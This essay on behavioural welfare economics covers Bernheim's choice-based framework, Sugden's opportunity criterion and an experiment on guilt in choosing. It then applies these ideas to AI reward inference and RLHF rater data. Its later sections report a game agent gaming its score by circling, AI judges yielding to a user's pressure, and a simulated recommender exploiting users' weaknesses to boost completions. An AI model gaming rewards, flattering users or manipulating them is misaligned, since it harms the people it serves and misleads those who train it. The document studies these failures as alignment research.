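The simplest test is to ask Norma what she expects each asset to pay. If she expects $19 from the investment, she is wrong about a fact, however she arrived at her valuation. Researchers could also add the $24 payment to the description of the investment and, separately, add her daily return at each price to the description of the plain promise. If the first addition raises her valuation of the investment from $14 to $18 and the second changes nothing, the $18 deserves deference. If the second also changes her valuation of the promise, the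 $18 is in doubt as well. If she understands that the investment pays $24 and still offers only $14, the two descriptions may be bringing different considerations to mind, and both valuations would count under Bernheim's rules.

Bernheim suggests testing whether people will pay to learn the final sum when they see only the interest rate, but pay nothing to learn the rate when they see the final sum. That result would be good evidence that they care about the final sum rather than the rate. The test could miss people who are confidently wrong, though, since someone who is sure the investment pays $19 has no reason to pay for the answer. A failed test on compound interest is therefore weak evidence on its own, but Sugden has not shown that better evidence cannot be obtained.

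### Ranking opportunities instead of outcomes

Sugden's own proposal avoids the question of which choices are mistakes. He addresses citizens deciding what arrangements they want for themselves, rather than a planner deciding what is good for them. Someone choosing a pension at 30 can see that a larger one is better without knowing whether, at 80, they will want to spend it on a world cruise, social care or a bequest.

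The opportunity criterion applies this reasoning to sets of options. A person gains when their set expands, even if their choices from it are inconsistent. Norman is better off with {salad, sandwich} than with {salad}, and we can know this without studying his choices. But the criterion does not rank {salad, soup} against {salad, sandwich}, because neither set contains the other. Thoma therefore doubts that it is more helpful than P*. The criterion also gives no guidance to the planner who has to order Norman's lunch.

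Most market changes expand some people's options and shrink others', so Sugden uses a further criterion for markets. An economy meets it if every trade a group could make among its members is either already open to them or clearly worse for some member than something that member could have without it. Every competitive equilibrium meets this criterion. Bernheim pointed out that an economy either passes or fails, so the criterion can't compare two that fail. Sugden agreed and sketched an extension that allows some comparisons. For example, opening trade between two separate economies, each in competitive equilibrium, would count as an increase in opportunity, even if price changes shrank some people's own options.

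Another objection is that people may want fewer options. Under Sugden's criterion, a shopper who buys nothing when offered thirty flavors of jam still counts as better off with the longer menu. Residents of a small town might wish they could stay away from a new hypermarket but be unable to resist its prices. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden argues that people want to constrain themselves less often than his critic Christian Schubert suggests. He later admitted that his book was perhaps too casual in its skepticism about self-control problems. In *Taking psychology seriously*, Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo call the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, and want it to take account of people's sense of competence and autonomy. Sugden answers that people can pursue these for themselves when they choose among their options.

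### Can informed people want the wrong things?

Sugden thinks Bernheim is too ready to overrule people, while Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, thinks Bernheim sometimes defers to them too much.

Sunstein begins with the distinction between direct and indirect judgments. Norma may want an apple for its own sake, which is a direct judgment, or as a means to a good snack, a good day or a good life, which is an indirect one. If only a good life counts as an end, nearly every real choice is indirect, and a rule to respect direct judgments hardly restrains regulators. If ends can be more specific, such as living dangerously or getting drunk fairly often, the rule does restrain them. Sunstein doesn't think regulators should always follow it even then, because well-informed people might choose lives that are painful, brutal or short, which he says are bad on any reasonable account.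 He therefore treats deference to informed, unbiased choices as a presumption that regulators can set aside, though only with great caution.

Bernheim refuses to overrule direct judgments because he sees no objective basis for ranking an analyst's idea of a good life above the person's own. Sunstein replies that an analyst may have more than an opinion, such as evidence that people wrongly predict what they will like. But Bernheim can already treat some of those cases as misinformed indirect judgments. Sunstein describes a car buyer, Sarah Masters, who turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear camera. Bernheim can discard her choice if evidence shows that she misunderstands how much the camera would help her, but overruling her when she understands this and does not care requires a theory of what makes a life good.

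Sunstein is right that refusing to overrule a person's judgment about her own ends also takes a position on what welfare is, and that no finding in economics establishes that position. But he offers no method for identifying bad ends outside extreme cases, and he thinks the range of good lives is very wide. He also says that regulators almost always deal with indirect judgments, which are about means rather than ends, so the disagreement would seldom change a policy.

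### When choosing brings guilt or pride

Choices can mislead a planner even when people are well informed and the planner accepts their goals. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky's *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024, revised 2025) considers people who care about the experience of choosing as well as its result. In an example taken from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, Norma divides some money between herself and a friend. She can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. But she would most like someone else to decide and give her all of it, so a planner who copied her choices would not give her what she wants most.

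Asking Norma who should decide does not help, because she would still feel responsible if she handed the decision to someone who was certain to give her everything. She therefore keeps the decision and splits the money.

Let U(X, x) be her well-being when she picks x from the menu X. Now add any amount W(X) that depends on the menu but not on what she picks:

Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X).

For any two options x and y on the same menu, W(X) cancels:

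Ũ(X, x) − Ũ(X, y) = U(X, x) − U(X, y).

U and Ũ therefore predict the same choice from every menu. But they can disagree about which menu is better for her, because moving from menu X′ to menu X″ changes her well-being by an extra W(X″) − W(X′), which could be any amount.

Suppose Norma's well-being is 5 if she chooses the equal split, 3 if she chooses to keep everything, and 4 if someone else gives her everything. She is then better off making the decision herself. If the strain of deciding lowers her well-being by 3 whichever option she chooses, the numbers become 2, 0 and 4. She still picks the equal split, but she is now better off if someone else decides.

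Bernheim and colleagues prove that the problem remains when researchers also observe choices between menus, or between menus of menus, up to any fixed level. Researchers can avoid the problem by assuming that the act of choosing at the highest level they observe does not itself cause feelings, but they cannot test this assumption with data up to that level.

Bernheim and Rangel had encountered this problem in the example of Norman's lunch and set it aside by treating the conditions of choosing as a frame. But Norma's guilt affects her well-being, which a frame, by assumption, does not do.

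As a remedy, Bernheim and colleagues propose treating each option as a bundle of feelings. They ask people what feelings each option brings, then use people's choices to estimate the weight of each feeling. Finally, they ask what people feel when someone else decides, and apply the same weights to those feelings.

They tried this online in 2021 with 2,800 participants and dropped 60 from the analysis. In seven games, participants chose how to divide money with a partner. In the first game, they could take $2 and give their partner 50 cents, or take $4 and give nothing. The games gradually made sharing more attractive, and in the last, the choice was between $2 each and $2.50 for the participant alone. In eight other tasks, a computer imposed one of the same divisions. About half the participants could also take between $3 and $5 to leave a game without their partner ever learning of it. Participants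 rated from 1 to 5 how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction each outcome brought.

The share of participants choosing the fairer division rose from 32% in the first game to 83% in the last. The table gives the estimated change in the chance of choosing an option when one of its ratings rises from lowest to highest and the others stay fixed.

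| Feeling | Change in the chance of choosing the option (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | +39 |
| Happiness | +31 |
| Financial satisfaction | +28 |
| Fairness | +2 |
| Pride | +1 |
| Unfairness | −10 |
| Guilt | −13 |

Guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction matter here even when people rate the options equally for happiness and overall satisfaction. This supports Bernheim's earlier argument that a single question about happiness leaves out things people care about.

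Participants got more well-being from a division when the computer imposed it, without showing the alternative, than when they chose it themselves. The difference was larger for the selfish divisions. Choices therefore exaggerate how much people gain from the fairer division over the selfish one, and can even reverse the ranking. Bernheim and colleagues also criticized the common practice of measuring the burden of a request to share by what people will give up to avoid it. In their experiment, this typically understated the benefit of having the chance to share, because the option to leave made playing less attractive, and vice versa.

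The stakes were a few dollars, but in separate surveys people said that unpleasant feelings made them avoid important decisions about their finances, health and careers.

This gives reports of feelings a much larger role than they had in 2016, when Bernheim used them to help predict what people would choose and choices alone determined welfare. The reports now describe what people receive, and choices determine how much each part of it counts toward their welfare. In 2016, Bernheim would not believe that Norman was better off with a salad he would never order in any setting. But the new method could show that Norma would be better off if someone gave her all the money, even though she never takes all of it in any setting.

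The method assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states, which Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge is contentious. This excludes, for example, wanting a friend to do well even if one never hears about it. The method also requires the weights on feelings to stay the same across situations, whereas the 2016 paper allowed them to vary with what the circumstances bring to mind. Bernheim and colleagues tested for this stability by using weights from the games with an option to leave to predict choices in the other games, and the predictions were accurate. But participants made choices in both sets of games. The same test cannot show whether the weights hold when the computer decides, because participants then have no choice to predict.

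## Inferring human values for AI systems, 2015 to 2026

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also have to infer people's wants from conflicting choices. They train many AI systems to maximize a reward function, which scores each action or outcome, and a hand-written reward function can easily leave something out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game in which a system trained to score points learned to go round in circles, crashing, and never finished the course.

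A reward function specifies the goals an AI system should serve. Reward inference estimates this function from human behavior, as an alternative to writing it by hand. It is revealed preference analysis done by a computer, so it also needs some account of how people make mistakes.

### Why reward inference needs a model of error

The usual account is that people pick what is best for them, apart from random slips. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes one version as the most common. In it, the chance that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U is the option's value to the person and β measures how reliably they choose. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. If cake is worth 1 more than an apple and β is 1, they pick cake about 73% of the time. With the same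 β, an analyst can infer the gap in value from the 73%.

The method fails when a person consistently errs in the same direction. For example, it would classify someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit as valuing smoking.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), first posted online in 2015, describes an early program that infers a person's tastes, false beliefs and impatience together. In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

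Alice and Beth both multiply the value of a reward d days away by a factor such as 1/(1 + d). They therefore prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (which counts as $3.44) to $100 in 30 days ($3.23). Similarly, they prefer the cafe from a distance but the donuts at the shop door, a switch that only Beth foresees.

When an agent ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, the program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. A program that didn't allow for this kind of impatience inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain paths like Alice's and Beth's, and these people also favored explanations based on temptation. The program's inferences therefore roughly matched people's, though this doesn't show that those inferences are correct.

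Under Bernheim's definition, only Alice's choice of route could be a mistake. She misjudged where the short route would lead her, so an analyst could discard that choice. But she knew what she was buying at the donut shop, so that choice still counts. If she would also have picked the cafe when committing herself in advance, P* does not rank the donut shop and the cafe. Evans and colleagues can favor the cafe only because their model defines a preference as what the person would want without the discounting.

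In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and then tried to infer their reward functions from their behavior. Treating a systematically biased person as only noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behavior and keeping the initial guess. But when the bias was modeled correctly, biased behavior could reveal more than rational behavior. In one simulation, a rational driver merged the same way whether or not they cared about speed, but a short-sighted driver began to overtake on the right if they cared about speed.

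Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody can observe a real person's reward function and compare it with the inferred one. An analyst studying real people therefore can't identify the right model of error by checking which one infers rewards most accurately.

### One behavior, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone can't settle the matter. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns goals into actions. A pair (p, R) fits if it produces the person's actual behavior in every situation. Suppose Norma always takes an apple over a slice of cake. At least three pairs fit:

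| Reward from apple | Reward from cake | How Norma chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the option with the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | She takes the option with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | She takes the apple whatever the rewards are |

A system that served Norma's goals would bring apples to the first Norma and cake to the second, but the third has no goals to serve. Watching her for longer doesn't reveal which Norma she is, because all three explanations predict everything she does.

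Choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Norma's behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The explanation without goals is close to this minimum because it needs little more than a description of the behavior. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two changes of sign, so those two are about equally simple.

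They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is far from the simplest, since it has to say how strong each bias is and when it operates. The whole argument assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short. However, the symmetry between R and −R is enough on its own to cause trouble. An analyst needs what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and observation can't supply them.

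Observing how a person makes decisions internally may not remove the need for assumptions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and stays in the game. She may want money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Someone who inspected her decision procedure could tell which is true only if they already knew what each quantity in it stood for.

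Bernheim's example of Norman and Norma has the same structure. They agree on how people choose but disagree about which of two scales measures how good an option is. Suppose soup scores 5 on the first scale and 4 on the second, while cake scores 8 and 3. Both clear the second scale's threshold of 2, so people choose the cake, which scores higher on the first. Norman trusts the second scale and thinks soup would be better for them, while Norma trusts the first and thinks they chose well. Their daughter Felicity thinks people care about both and struggle to reconcile them.

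Reports of well-being might show which parent is right if they tracked only one of the scales. Bernheim expects them to track both, because attractive options tend to be more noticeable. So even knowing exactly how people choose would not settle the argument about welfare.

### What evidence of understanding adds

This result also applies to Bernheim's framework, which rests on normative assumptions of its own. His premise that people choose what they judge best for themselves rules out the second and third Normas in the table, which no record of her choices could do.

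The framework adds evidence about what people understood, such as their answers to factual questions. But the analyst still has to assume that people understood those questions and answered sincerely, which is itself an assumption about the planner. The framework requires less than a complete model of human error, and its requirements are easier to check.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming instead that many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and attention. This gives the analyst a reason to reject the hypothesis that Norma always does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and doubted that they would work in practice, because a habit might make sense only for the conditions in which humans evolved, and what evolution selected for differs from what humans want.

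Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Bernheim that people construct preferences, and suggest modeling this in stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides. Some options may remain unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go well beyond Bernheim in their larger conclusion that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate, rather than target preferences.

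In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the shard theory of human values, which bears on where constructed judgments come from. In this theory, past rewards leave people with many influences on their decisions, called shards, and different situations activate different shards. A reader suggested that the theory might derive constructed preference from first principles. One of the two replied that on both accounts people have no hidden set of true preferences and context has a large role, but the aims differ. Bernheim looks for situations in which people choose with understanding and infers preferences from those choices. Shard theory is meant to predict which neural circuits a person will develop and how the person will then behave. Even if it succeeded, an analyst would still have to decide which of the resulting choices to count.

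### Training on human ratings

Developers have applied reward inference most widely in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training chatbots on human ratings. Raters usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their picks:

chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

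The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. If raters pick A over B 80% of the time, the formula puts A's score about 1.39 above B's. If they split evenly, A and B get the same score. The formula therefore treats two answers that P* would leave unranked as equally good, or treats one as slightly better than the other.

Raters also differ from the people in Bernheim's examples, who choose for their own benefit. A rater often judges an answer meant for someone else, by a standard such as helpfulness. This is closer to answering a survey question about happiness, where responses depend heavily on how people interpret the words.

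Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Even if both rate consistently, averaging their ratings would mix answers to two different questions.

### How stable are the ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who had scored very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. These pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harmfulness of a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

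They classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference and 14 to constructed preferences. For example, one rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of the other five cases, four looked like confusion about the task and one like a real but unsettled view. The classification left out consistent ratings, so these proportions describe only the inconsistent ones.

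In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better, since someone who scores nearly everything 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

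Bernheim's rules would not allow the filter on this evidence alone. The two scores for the answer about Kanye may both be informed judgments, in which case both should count. The two scores for the reactor request look more like a misunderstanding, but it would help to ask the rater how they understood each request.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from AI systems. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why they had selected it. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

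The 91% figure for those who did not object overstates how little people knew about their own choices. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation fitted the answer they had originally picked, in 21% it fitted the substitute, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. The page also showed only one answer, so they couldn't compare the two again. The swap came after they had chosen, so failing to notice it doesn't mean the original choice was wrong.

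Wu then tried AI systems as judges. The experimenter calmly and falsely told each of 15 models that it had picked the other answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. When the experimenter instead disagreed with the choice and urged the model to reconsider, the 13 models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Removing the model's original reasoning from the conversation made four models much more likely to accept the false claim. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer models, but they are evidence against assuming that an AI judge will be steadier than a person.

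In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on a standard set of 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16% of the labels halved a smaller model's average score gap between better and worse answers, and reversing 33% halved a larger model's. Yet reversing 30% lowered the smaller model's accuracy at predicting which answer raters preferred by only 4.5 percentage points.

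If 80% of raters favor A and someone reverses 30% of the labels at random, 62% of the labels still favor A. The gap in scores shrinks from 1.39 to about 0.49, but A stays ahead, so when errors are random, a halved gap is less serious than it sounds. Errors that raters share are more dangerous because collecting more ratings does not cancel them. Wu found that reversing the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

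### An illustration: the rater who misses an error

Suppose a user asks how much a 15% tip on an $80 meal is. Answer A is friendly and detailed but gives the tip as $15. Answer B is just "$12", which is correct. A rater skims both and picks A. When someone points out the error, the rater switches to B.

In Step 1, the analyst asks whether the first choice was a mistake. The rater can calculate percentages and had the figures, so believing that A was correct is a characterization failure. The switch to B meets the second condition, that the rater would choose differently without the misunderstanding. To check that the correction hadn't just made the rater stricter about accuracy, the analyst could have other raters work out the tip before they see either answer. If they also choose B, there is a strong case for dropping the original choice.

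A third answer, C, gives $12 and explains the calculation. Every rater who knows the right tip prefers both B and C to A. Between B and C, each rater picks C after reading a run of short answers and B after reading a run of long ones. Nobody has misunderstood anything, so all these choices count. In Step 2, P* ranks B and C above A for each rater, but doesn't rank B against C. Since the raters saw only pairs, the analyst must also check for cycles, though there are none here.

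Under ordinary training, by contrast, if 80% of raters missed the error, A would score 1.39 above B, and hiring more raters of the same kind would only make that result look more certain. Correcting the misunderstanding would fix that ranking, but the reward model would still give B and C one number each. If raters picked C over B in 60% of comparisons, C would score about 0.41 higher and training would push the chatbot toward longer answers, even though that gap might reflect only how often raters had just read short ones.

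Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest two methods that a developer could use to keep the partial ranking: giving each answer a range of scores, or giving it separate scores for accuracy and brevity. The chatbot must still produce one answer. It would use the ranking to avoid A, and could choose between B and C on other grounds, such as whether the user had asked for an explanation.

### Who decides what counts as a misunderstanding?

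The tip can be checked with arithmetic, but many ratings can't be checked this way. Suppose a rater prefers a gentle answer about a medical risk to a blunt one. The framework would discard the rating if the rater didn't understand the danger, but keep it if the rater understood the danger and cared more about tact. A developer might assume the rater didn't understand when the rater did.

Bernheim wants analysts to state their evidence for each exclusion so that others can judge it. This practice is also useful for developers, who write the instructions and decide which ratings to keep, but it won't always produce agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The safest exclusions rest on a fact the rater would accept on seeing it.

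### When the system controls the frame

Bernheim's frames are mostly conditions that an analyst finds or sets up. A chatbot or recommendation system can create frames itself, and may receive more reward for creating some than others.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day from 1,000. In the simulation, users are more likely to finish a video if it suits their tastes or exploits their weaknesses, but only suiting their tastes makes them better off. When the system was given information about both and chose videos to maximize the chance of finishing, users finished about 77% of them but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4. When it chose the videos users would most enjoy, they finished only 46%, but the average score was about +3.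 The simulation shows how a system that treats finished videos as evidence of value can harm users while appearing to succeed. Because the split between tastes and weaknesses is built in, it can't show how large the problem is in practice.

P* gives some protection here, because adding choices to the domain can break a ranking but never create one. If users prefer B to A in frames the system doesn't control, the system can't get A ranked above B by showing A in a flattering frame, even a million times. With ordinary training, those million choices could outweigh the rest.

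This protection weakens if the system can get users to pick A over B even once without misleading them, because P* then no longer ranks B above A, and A may become an acceptable answer. If every observed choice comes from a frame that the system designed, P* will reflect the system's influence. To prevent this, someone would have to collect choices independently of the system and keep them in the domain.

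### When no rater can understand the options

A rater might have to compare two 50,000-line computer programs, or two plans whose effects depend on science that no one involved knows. Step 1 would discard every direct comparison in such cases.

Bernheim's most relevant suggestion is to use people's reports of happiness and other reactions to predict what they would choose if they understood their options. But the analyst needs to observe some informed choices to learn how those reactions relate to choice, and must assume the same relationship holds in the new case.

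Often the raters could judge results instead. Raters who can't read a payroll program can still know that they want it to pay everyone the right amount, and tests can establish which program does. This fits Bernheim's view that people are the final authority on their ends but can be wrong about means. Judging results works less well when they come too late or can't be undone. Another AI system could explain the options to the raters, in the role of Bernheim's neutral adviser, but it would then control how the choice was framed, and the raters would have no way to check the explanation.

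If no informed choices remain, P* gives no usable ranking. Read literally, its definition would rank each option above the other, because nobody has made an acceptable choice of either. Bernheim and Rangel exclude this case by requiring at least one acceptable choice from every menu.
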